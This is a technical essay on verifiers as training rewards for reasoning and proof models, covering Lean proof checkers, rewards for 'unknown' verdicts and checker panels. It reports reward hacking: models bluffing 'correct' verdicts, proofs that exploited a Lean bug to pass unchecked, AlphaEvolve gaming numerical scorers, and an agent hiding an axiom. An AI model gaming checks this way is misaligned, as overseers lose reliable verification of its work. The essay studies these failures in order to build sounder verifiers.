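Most evidence on these choices comes from responses that hit a length limit before reaching a final answer, so the verifier has nothing to judge. DAPO, the GRPO variant used in the arithmetic experiments, leaves these responses out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that penalizing them would also penalize reasoning that was correct up to the cutoff.

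*EasyPPO* (2026) shows the danger of leaving cut-off answers out of training. It uses PPO, a method in which a second model, the critic, learns to predict rewards. Including the cut-off answers made reward collapse repeatedly. Leaving them out of both models' updates raised the reward of finished answers, but the share of answers cut off approached 100%, and overall reward stayed low. Keeping them in the critic's training restored some incentive to finish, though this alone did not make training stable.

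Omitting answers can also leave the policy with too little data to learn from. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good answers were long and routinely hit the length limit. With those answers omitted, too few remained in each group for their rewards to differ, so learning stopped, and the training loss did not reveal the cause. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

Other results conflict on whether omission helps. *SWE-Master* (2026), on software-engineering agents, found that omitting runs cut off by time or length limits led to collapse, although an earlier project, DeepSWE, had recommended it for stability. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to the starting model and the difficulty of the data. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found omission better in an early stage of training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and penalties better in the last stage, at about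 32,000. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) favours penalties even at about 8,000 tokens, where about 40% of answers were cut off at first. It found that penalties made answers more token-efficient and preserved the model's ability to improve later.

Differences in q may explain part of the disagreement. When the limit is tight, many of the cut-off answers would have been correct, so penalizing them discourages good work. Answers that don't finish even within a generous limit are less likely to have become correct. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) separates the two cases by omitting a cut-off answer only if it is not already incorrect and does not repeat itself. This gave more stable training and better final performance than omitting all cut-off answers or none.

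### When a reward pays for an unconfirmed verdict

If unknown gets partial credit, for example 0.5 where an accepted answer gets 1 and a rejected one 0, the policy scores higher by making its answers impossible to judge on any problem with a pass rate below 50%. An answer that reliably triggers unknown scores 0.5 every time, while an honest attempt's average score equals the pass rate.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this incentive in models that judge programs. Tests can reveal a bug but cannot prove that there is none, so a verifier whose tests find no bug has grounds only for answering "unknown". Rewarding it for answering "correct" in that case means rewarding a verdict it has not confirmed.

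In the code task, a model reads a description and a Python function. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, or answer "correct" without evidence. For example, one function should compute a term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 1)d but uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, it returns 7 rather than 9, so answering "buggy" with this input proves the bug and earns a reward r. The answer "correct" is not checked, so it always earns b, even as a bluff on a buggy function.

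Let p be the probability that the model's proposed input reveals the bug. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the expected average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this from each answer's expected reward gives:

- advantage of a bluff: (b − pr)(n − k)/n
- advantage of an attempt to prove the bug: (pr − b)k/n

Training on buggy programs therefore favours honest attempts only if pr/b is above 1. With b = 0.3 and p = 0.735, the values for one of the code models, r must exceed about 0.41. The advantages used here leave out the usual division by the standard deviation, which would change the threshold.

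Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions. Two used code, one used school mathematics problems, and four used Datalog, a simple logic language in which a program can check every proof. A run counted as collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, but a value above 1 did not guarantee a good result. The table shows one code model after 100 training steps.

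| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy (%) | Correct programs called correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 66 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 |
| 2 | 74 | 79 |
| 3 | 93 | 45 |

The run at 1.25 first fell to 0% and was still recovering at step 100. It fell because the training data included correct programs, and reinforcing the answer "correct" on those also makes the model say "correct" about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for this effect. Honesty then rises at a given step only if p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The effect fades once the model has settled on its answers for the correct programs. On code, honesty rises from the start only when pr/b is above about 2.1.

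The same spillover also works in reverse, which limits how high the ratio can usefully go. Above a ratio of about 2.2, rewards for finding bugs also train the model to call correct programs buggy, which explains the drop to 45% in the last row.

Giving no reward for the answer "correct" would probably not solve the problem on code. Every answer about a correct program would then get zero reward, so only buggy programs would produce updates. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model on buggy programs alone, it was calling every correct program buggy by step 30.

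The "race" in the title happens just below the threshold, where bluffs replace honest attempts while the remaining honest attempts get better. To isolate the effect of checking, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the starting model's success rate, so that both rewards had the same expected value at first. They ran nine matched pairs below the threshold. Of the checked runs, five stayed honest or recovered, two ended in between and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed, because the lottery didn't reward better evidence.

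This suggests starting with high rewards for verified claims and reducing them once the model has improved. A Datalog model first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs stayed at least 67% honest in three later runs with pr/b at 0.92, calculated from its original success rate. When the model was trained at that ratio from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was at most 47% after 160 steps.

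The models could collapse without losing the ability to tell true claims from false ones. A simple classifier, fitted to one Datalog model's internal activations before training, still separated the two after the collapse.

The mathematics condition applied the idea to a policy that can answer "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong or unparseable answer scored −λ. By Chow's rule, a model with accuracy p should answer if λ is below p/(1 − p), which was 2.34 here. With λ at four times that threshold, the model declined at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With λ at 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy had improved enough to make answering worthwhile.

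The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, and each code setting was run once. The exact thresholds may differ in other setups, but the comparison between certain and uncertain credit applies to any reward that gives credit for an "unknown".

### How competitions price an unknown

SV-COMP's tools report that a program satisfies its specification ("true") or violates it ("false"). Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give the current points:

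| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "true" | +2 |
| Wrong "true" (a wrong proof) | −32 |
| Correct "false" | +1 |
| Wrong "false" (a false alarm) | −16 |
| Anything else, including unknown | 0 |

Each tool has 15 minutes of processor time per task. If a program satisfies its specification with probability q, reporting "true" earns 2q − 32(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only when q exceeds 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for "false" is also about 94%, so a tool should report "unknown" when either answer would be less likely than that to be correct.

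For many tasks, the tool must also supply a witness, which is evidence that a separate program, called a validator, can confirm. Where the rules require a confirmed witness, a correct verdict without one scores no points. If validators confirm only half of a tool's correct proofs, the break-even point for "true" rises to 97%.

These points would work badly as a training reward for a policy that has yet to learn its task. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so −32, 0 and +2 are equivalent to 0, 32 and 34. On this scale, "unknown" would earn 94% of the reward for a correct proof, so a policy that succeeds less than 94% of the time would learn to answer "unknown".

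The Lean Kernel Arena, which compares checkers for Lean proofs, ranks errors by kind instead of adding up points. It sorts checkers by:

1. the number of invalid proofs accepted;
2. the number of valid proofs rejected;
3. the time taken to check mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, with checkers that cannot do so placed below those that can;
4. the number of tests declined.

Crashes and timeouts count as declined tests, which do not affect correctness scores. Accepting one more invalid proof outweighs any number of correct verdicts.

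The current round has 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The checker lean4lean wrongly rejected seven of the valid proofs and judged the rest correctly. It ranks just below overfull, which is written in the typesetting language TeX and made no errors but declined 67 tests. Under the same rules, a checker that declined every test would also rank above lean4lean. These rules suit a search for unsound checkers, but a trainer who ranked verifiers this way could end up with one that never rewards anything.

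Declining does not guarantee soundness either. The Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker that declines proofs outside the part of Lean it supports and calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". The checker declined 11 of the invalid proofs but accepted two others. One of the two came from a test for undeclared universes, which are levels in Lean's hierarchy of types. Declining proofs that use unsupported features does not prevent errors when the checker mishandles a feature it treats as supported.

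## Accepting only a restricted class of proofs and answers

A verifier can also reject answers that it is able to process. If it cannot safely distinguish the correct answers in some class from the incorrect ones, the designer can ban the whole class, including the correct answers. For example, a teacher might give no marks for answers without working, because an answer from a pupil who solved the problem mentally looks the same as one that was copied.

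A ban of this kind is more reliable during training than a confidence threshold. A program can usually check exactly whether an answer belongs to the banned class, so if training makes such answers ten times as common, the verifier rejects ten times as many. It is hard to choose a class that contains most of the dangerous answers and few that the policy needs.

### A proof's path through Comparator

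A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. Compiling the file runs the tactics, which build a formal proof for the kernel to check. But a Lean file can also contain ordinary programs, new definitions and new axioms, so it may compile without proving what it appears to prove.

Comparator checks proofs from people or models that may be trying to cheat. It is maintained by the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used it to grade models' attempts to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. The best of five models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%, or about two problems, and the others scored zero. Wrongly accepting one more proof would have raised the best score by half.

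The documentation of Lean's *Comparator* sets out the procedure:

1. The designer supplies a trusted file that contains the statement and a placeholder where the proof should be. The submission repeats the statement and adds a proof.
2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what they can change on the computer, and exports the results as data.
3. It checks that the submitted statement, and every definition on which the statement depends, is identical to the trusted version.
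4. It finds all the axioms that the proof uses and rejects the proof if any of them is not on a permitted list.
5. It runs the whole submission through the kernel again from the beginning.

Adamczewski and Bloom permitted only Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes equivalent propositions equal, the second governs quotients (treating related objects as the same object), and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. They also ran the model and Comparator in separate containers without network access, and passed only the submission's text between them.

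Each rule excludes a kind of wrong acceptance, and each can cost some correct proofs.

| Rule | Wrong acceptances it excludes | Correct proofs it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean copy of Lean and its library | Proofs that pass only because the submitter altered the software | Proofs that use additions to the library and do not include them |
| Sandboxed compilation | Files whose code changes the verdict while compiling | Proofs whose tactics need outside programs or files |
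| Identical statement | Proofs of an easier or merely similar theorem | Proofs of an equivalent theorem that omit the step to the required one |
| Identical definitions | Theorems made trivial by changing what a word means | Proofs that restate the problem with an equivalent definition |
| Permitted axioms only | Proofs that assume the result or leave a gap | Proofs that assume a known but unformalised theorem, or rely on compiled calculations |
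| Second pass through the kernel | Proofs that the kernel never checked | Proofs that take too long to check again |

Most of these losses are easy to avoid. Someone who has proved a stronger theorem can add a line that derives the required one. Missing background theory is a bigger obstacle. If an argument relies on a standard result that nobody has added to mathlib, the model must prove that result too, which may take more work than the argument itself. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. They also give no credit for reducing a conjecture to another famous open problem, although mathematicians might value such a result.

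An acceptance can still be wrong if the kernel, Comparator itself or the sandbox is faulty. Lean's documentation also lists the operating system and hardware beneath the sandbox as components that must be trusted, and describes an optional second kernel.

Comparator can compare statements only if the designer has written the whole statement in advance, but some tasks leave part of it to the solver. In the documentation's example, the solver must supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver who supplies the Riemann hypothesis itself also passes, because every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore calls for an additional verifier, possibly a person, on all tasks of this type.

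Adamczewski and Bloom avoided such tasks by restricting the questions. One of their problems is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has three conjectures, one for each number, and a model can prove or disprove any of them.

### The price of a stricter check

SafeVerify, another checker, also compares the submission with a trusted file and reruns the proof through the kernel. Its comparison is broader than Comparator's because it looks for every declaration in the trusted file, not only those the theorem's statement depends on.

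Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, compared SafeVerify and Comparator with their own faster checker on 1,000 requests from users of their service. Their checker tests for gaps, extra axioms and altered statements but skips the second pass through the kernel. A typical request took about one second with their checker, 10 seconds with SafeVerify and 96 with Comparator. At the measured speeds, 1,000 requests would take about 40 minutes with their checker and more than ten hours with Comparator on the same machine.

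The checkers' verdicts differed much less than their speeds. Comparator agreed with the fast checker on all 938 requests that it finished within ten minutes, but ran out of time on the other 62. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that the other two checkers accepted. These proofs contained private helper lemmas, whose names Lean stores together with the name of their file. The same lemma therefore had different names in the trusted file and the submission, so SafeVerify reported it as missing.

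Xin and colleagues found no proofs in this sample that the fast checker wrongly accepted, but they show that someone can write a file that fools it. They consider the risk acceptable for users who are not trying to cheat. The risk is harder to accept when the checker is used to train a policy, because rewarding a rare kind of flawed proof can make it common. A low rate of such proofs in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low over a long training run.

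A prover can still score highly under a strict check. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, used SafeVerify to check proofs from a system that revises its work after each rejection. Using GPT-5.5, the system solved 670 of 672 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. When a checker rejects a proof for its form, a prover that can read the objection and try again may rewrite the proof.

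### Calculations that the kernel does not repeat

A program can prove some theorems by calculation. For example, it can prove that no whole number below 1,000 has a certain property by testing each one. Lean has two tactics for this. With `decide`, the kernel carries out the calculation step by step as part of checking the proof. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the result to the proof through an extra axiom, so the kernel doesn't repeat the calculation.

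The second tactic is much faster, but it requires trusting the compiler as well. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that compiler bugs, and a feature that lets users replace a function's implementation, have produced proofs of "false". Every statement follows from "false", so a policy that learned to exploit either one could "prove" any theorem. The kernel cannot distinguish these proofs from legitimate ones that use the tactic, because both rely on an axiom asserting that a calculation came out as claimed. Leaving that axiom off the permitted list rejects both kinds.

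A verifier that rejects proofs using `native_decide` will reject some real proofs. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, Ramos and Soria (2026) used Lean to analyse tournament results for 14 types of deck in the Pokémon trading card game. The kernel fully checks 2,482 of the project's 2,627 theorems, and the other 145, or 5.5%, use `native_decide`.

Those 145 theorems include the main results. One concerns a Nash equilibrium, a choice of deck mixes from which neither player can gain by switching. The equilibrium found does not include the most popular deck. Other theorems in the group show which decks should gain or lose players over time. A verifier with the standard axiom list would accept almost 95% of the project but reject most of its interesting results.

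These calculations were useful checks. Several times during development, the equilibrium test returned "false" because someone had swapped or duplicated rows in the table of results, and the failure led straight to the mistake. Ramos and Soria tried `decide` instead, but the kernel either got stuck or ran out of time on their loops as written. They think a version the kernel could check is possible, but it would require a lot of rewriting and take much longer to check.

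Mian and Siddique (2026) also accepted that tradeoff in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴*, which proves the conjecture up to 10¹⁴ without `native_decide`. The conjecture is that three consecutive whole numbers are never all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3².

Their argument first reduces the calculation. If n, n + 1 and n + 2 are all powerful, n must be odd, because otherwise either n or n + 2 would be divisible by 2 but not by 4, and so would not be powerful. They therefore only need to list the odd powerful numbers, find pairs that differ by 2 and check whether the number in between is powerful. Only seven such pairs exist below 10¹⁴. The first is 25 and 27, and the number between them, 26 = 2 × 13, is not powerful.

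Listing the numbers inside the kernel was the hard part. A single calculation worked up to 10⁸ but ran into memory limits at 10⁹. Mian and Siddique also had to write their own square-root function, because the kernel could not evaluate the one in the library. They split the range into intervals and proved once that a successful check of an interval catches every pair in it. The kernel then checked 3,524 intervals, each in a separate process, for this result and an earlier one up to 10¹². The checks took about 46 hours of processor time, 16 for the range up to 10¹² and 30 for the range up to 10¹⁴. The larger range was feasible because its checks used a shared table instead of repeating the same work in every interval. Rerunning the checks up to 10¹² with such a table took about a twenty-fourth of the time.

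Ordinary programs have searched for such triples up to 10²², a hundred million times as far. A result of this kind was still possible under the ban, but it covered a far smaller range and took considerable skill to obtain. A training run that allows ten minutes per proof would reject the finished proof anyway.

### How gaps passed as proofs

The ban on gaps is different because it doesn't reject any complete proofs. A Lean user can leave a placeholder for an unfinished step, which lets the rest of the file compile with a warning. In older versions of Lean, a tactic that searches the library for a suitable step could leave such a gap without a warning. In some circumstances, Lean then reported success for a theorem the kernel had never checked.

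DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, triggered this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three claimed proofs from the model that depended on the bug. One was in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and two were in PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam competition. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

A later audit suggests that the problem affected far more than three proofs. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the same model on 659 PutnamBench problems in a version of Lean that still had the bug. They first counted a problem as solved if a file compiled and a text search found no placeholder. Then they used Lean to list the axioms each compiled proof used, which reveals hidden gaps.

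| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Relied on a gap | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were wrongly accepted. Quadrupling the number of independent attempts appeared to solve five more problems but actually solved only one more. The tree search uses the compiler's verdicts to choose which partial plans to pursue, so it may favor plans that trigger the bug. Vamshi and Yang do not claim that it does, since the same model also produced proofs that triggered the bug without the search.

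Every model could have exploited the flaw, but the same audit found no hidden gaps in successful proofs by two other provers, or in DeepSeek's successful proofs on three other sets of problems. These results don't establish how DeepSeek learned to exploit it, though training against a compiler with this bug would have rewarded doing so.

Comparator seems likely to catch this bug, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not address it. A theorem that never reached the kernel would either be missing from the exported data or depend on the axiom that stands for a gap, and Comparator's documented steps should reject both cases. Searching the text of a file is a much weaker check. Xin and colleagues describe a submission to another benchmark in which a coding agent added an axiom without writing the word "axiom". The file compiled normally, but checking which axioms the finished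 theorem depends on would lead to its rejection.

### Statements that do not say what was meant

All these rules assume that the designer's formal statement is correct. If it is wrong, Comparator will still require the submission to prove it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean benchmarks, including several versions of some of them, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a program could also certify the defect, for example by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem is false. Half of these certified defects were axioms in a single benchmark, which a prover could cite without proving them. The versions overlap and many of the other warnings may be harmless, so the totals are not error rates.

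Lean's arithmetic causes some of the defects. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark claims that the numbers of the form a² + 1 are a proper subset of those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true, because the first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and the second contains all of these and also 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so for b = 1 it computes 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5 instead of 2. It also gets 5 for b = 2 and b = 3. The second set therefore no longer contains 2, which makes the Lean version of the claim false.

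If the verifier is sound, no prover can earn a reward on a false statement, so every answer in the group for that statement scores zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements and tried two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two.

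Other mistakes make a problem too easy. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires proving an inequality and finding when equality holds, but a common Lean version omits the second part. An early version of another problem had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. The kernel correctly accepts valid proofs of these statements, but they should not count as solutions to the original problems. A stricter rule about proofs would not fix this.

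Checking a problem's translation into a formal language is harder than checking the proof. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find mismatches between informal problems and their Lean versions, it found 91% of the known errors, but only about a quarter of the mismatches it reported were real. Adamczewski and Bloom had a mathematician review every machine-translated statement.

Letting provers disprove a statement also helps reveal errors in it. Moalla and colleagues' system found several errors in a public library of formal conjectures by producing suspiciously short disproofs. One disproof refuted a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary assumption.

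### Restricting the answers in informal mathematics

When there is no formal proof to check, designers can restrict the form of the answer. A checker that makes errors on fractions and roots will make few on whole numbers. In 2025, DAPO used a language model to rewrite its training problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

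The marble problem could become: "The fraction of red marbles in lowest terms is m/n. What is m + n?" The answer is 4, which a checker can compare character by character. A policy that doesn't reduce 12/36 now answers 48, which is wrong because the rewritten question specifies lowest terms. But adding the two numbers also discards information, since 1/4 and 2/3, the wrong fractions from the earlier example, both become 5. If a quarter of the marbles were red, a policy that computed 2/3 would still be marked correct.

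Another restriction is to leave out questions whose answers are easy to guess. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from its reinforcement learning, along with questions that ask for a proof. They also removed questions that a model could answer correctly within eight tries without reasoning.

A verifier that checks only final answers correctly accepts a lucky guess, but the training update also reinforces whatever reasoning came with it. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses at random will be right at least once in about 90% of groups of eight attempts.

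A third approach accepts only answers that a program can test, such as a graph or an algorithm. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two benchmarks of open problems that work this way, HorizonMath and *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. They point out that most open problems call for a general proof, so they don't fit this approach. The tests are also not always reliable. HorizonMath compares a proposed formula with a very precise decimal value, so it also needs a language-model judge to reject an answer that just contains the decimal. In July 2026, the developers of *FrontierMath: Open Problems* removed two problems because the verifiers for them were not good enough at recognising correct solutions.

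### Scores that a search can exploit

Search can exploit a weak verifier even if no model is being trained. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, starts with a simple program and has a language model write many variations of it. An evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

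The first problem was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. A function's score is its smallest overlap over all shifts between 0 and 1, divided by the square of its total area. Mathematicians had already proved that this score cannot exceed 0.411.

The evaluator estimated the areas numerically, from the function's values at a limited number of points. Such an estimate can be badly wrong if the function varies wildly between those points. AlphaEvolve always eventually found such a function and got an impossibly high score. The error was obvious here because the scores exceeded a known limit, but many problems have no known limit to check scores against.

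Georgiev and colleagues say that they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equally wide intervals. The area under a step function is a finite sum, so the function can no longer behave irregularly between sample points. They used this restriction on several related problems and improved the known bounds. The restriction excludes every smooth curve, including the one behind the best known example for the first problem, but enough narrow steps can approximate most curves. They used 50,000 steps on one related problem.

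Exact arithmetic was another remedy. One problem required the evaluator to find the last place where a function changes sign. Computers usually round numbers to a fixed number of digits, and a small rounding error can turn a negative value near zero into a positive one. Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator with rounding, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they could not build a verifier without using fractions and extra digits.

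Rounding error is acceptable if a theorem shows that it doesn't invalidate the result. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve's evaluator added up all the overlaps in a proposed arrangement, and rounding often kept the total from reaching exactly zero. But if the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. No such argument supports the rule described earlier that accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000.

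A designer can also search with a rough score and accept results only from a stricter one. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) looks for large shapes that fit through a winding three-dimensional corridor. During the search, the shape consists of small cubes, and a cube counts if its centre is inside the corridor at every position on a list. The score can be too high because it ignores the rest of the cube and what happens between those positions. The paper uses this score only to rank candidates and certifies the final volumes with a separate procedure.

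Exact scoring does not help if a candidate can use information that makes the task trivial. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that tracks progress through a geometric procedure. In early runs, some candidates relied on signals such as the number of objects created so far, which show how long the procedure has been running but do not measure real progress. Some perfect scores also came from weak tests or faulty scoring.

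### What the policy learns from a restricted class

A restricted verifier rewards an answer only if it is correct and belongs to the accepted class. Suppose a verifier rejects proofs that use `native_decide`, and a policy has two ways to prove a certain kind of theorem. Long calculations give a correct proof 60% of the time, but half of those proofs need `native_decide`. An algebraic argument gives a correct proof 40% of the time and never needs it. The verifier accepts 30% of the attempts by calculation and 40% of the algebraic ones, so training favours algebra even though calculation is more often correct.

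This bias can be harmless for proofs. The algebraic argument still proves the theorem, and the policy loses little as long as it can find an acceptable proof for every problem. It may even learn something useful, such as how to arrange a calculation so that the kernel can check it. The policy loses more when the only practical proofs are in the banned class, as with the largest searches for powerful numbers.

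Restricting the questions, by contrast, removes whole subjects from training. A policy that sees only problems with integer answers gets no direct practice in writing proofs or describing all the solutions of an equation. It may still improve at these tasks through what it learns elsewhere, but neither the rewards nor a test with the same restriction can measure that improvement. One such test is the AIME, an American school competition that developers often use to evaluate reasoning models, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

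## Requiring several checkers to agree

A designer can also leave the checkers unchanged and accept an answer only if several of them accept it. The designer then doesn't have to decide in advance which answers are dangerous, but the checkers must make different mistakes. Checkers do this less often than one might expect, even when different people wrote them.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose each of k checkers accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability r. Suppose also that the checkers' verdicts are independent, given whether the answer is correct.

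- A wrong answer passes only if every checker accepts it. Multiplying the k probabilities gives a^k.
- A correct answer passes only if no checker rejects it, which has probability (1 − r)^k. The panel therefore wrongly rejects it with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k.

With a = r = 0.1, a panel of three cuts the probability of accepting a wrong answer a hundredfold, to 0.1³ = 0.001, but nearly triples the probability of rejecting a correct one, to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

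The panel's J is (1 − r)^k − a^k, which falls from 0.80 for one checker to about 0.73 for three. The three-checker panel rejects another 17.1 percentage points of the correct answers but only another 9.9 points of the wrong ones. J weights a point of either error equally, so a designer who went by J alone would keep the single checker.

A panel of checkers has higher precision than a single checker. Each extra checker multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted by (1 − r)/a, which is 9 here. On a problem with a pass rate of 10%, the ratio starts at 1 to 9. It becomes 1 to 1 after one checker and 81 to 1 after three, so precision rises from 50% to 98.8%.

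A majority vote among the same three checkers accepts a wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, and rejects a correct one with the same probability. Its J is 0.944, far above the unanimous panel's, but its precision on that problem is only 79%. Which rule is better therefore depends on whether the designer cares more about J or precision.

The share of correct answers lost by requiring unanimity depends on how often each checker rejects correct answers, not on how often it accepts wrong ones. Three checkers that each reject one correct answer in a thousand together reject at most 0.3% of them. The rule therefore suits checkers that mainly err by accepting wrong answers, as language-model judges often do. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the answers that verifiers disagreed about were mostly incorrect, which is a reason to treat disagreement as a rejection.

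### A blind spot that every checker shares

Now suppose that every checker accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and that this kind makes up a share s of all the wrong answers. On the rest, the checkers err independently with probability b. The panel's rate of wrong acceptances is then

s + (1 − s)b^k

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first stays the same, so adding checkers with the same blind spot cannot bring the rate below s. In the table, each checker still accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The last two columns assume a shared blind spot of 2%, and the precision figures assume a pass rate of 10%.

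| Checkers | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, 2% blind spot | Precision, 2% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 2.7% | 77% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 80% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 2.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 65% | under 0.001% | 2.0% | 66% |

With three checkers, the shared blind spot makes wrong acceptances about 20 times as common as they would be if the checkers' errors were independent. Adding more checkers lowers even precision, because each one rejects more correct answers and almost no additional wrong ones.

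Training can make the blind spot larger, because the share s is measured over the policy's current wrong answers and grows if the policy learns to produce wrong answers that every checker accepts. The policy gets no reward for exploiting a flaw in only one checker as long as another checker rejects the answer. Requiring unanimity can therefore remove many exploitable errors and still leave one that the policy can find.

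Overlap among wrong rejections has the opposite effect, since the panel then rejects fewer correct answers. If all three checkers reject the same 10% of correct answers, the panel loses 10% of them, instead of the 27% it would lose if each checker's wrong rejections were independent.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers relied on errors being independent long before anyone trained language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system compares the results. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if they disagreed. This conservative design accepted delays from needless red signals to reduce the risk of a crash from a wrong green one.

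*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because shared tests might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

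The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two from the University of California failed on all of them. Using either of those two as a second check would have caught none of the first program's failures, although the students who wrote the programs at the two universities had not met during the work. Programs from different universities were as likely to share faults as programs from the same one.

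The shared faults came from misunderstandings that several students had independently. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

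Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. That alone would make multiplying the checkers' average miss rates underestimate how often they all miss a wrong answer. Suppose three checkers have nothing in common, but half of the wrong answers are easy to catch and half are hard. Each checker misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones, or 10% on average. The panel then misses (0.01³ + 0.19³)/2, or about 0.34%, which is more than three times the 0.1% you get by cubing the average.

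Their result concerns one small program, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence predicts, not that it never works. The problem can be worse for verifiers. Two programs that fail on the same input may produce different wrong outputs, in which case comparing the outputs reveals the failure. But verifiers usually only accept or reject, and two such verifiers that are wrong about the same answer always agree, so comparing their verdicts can't reveal the error.

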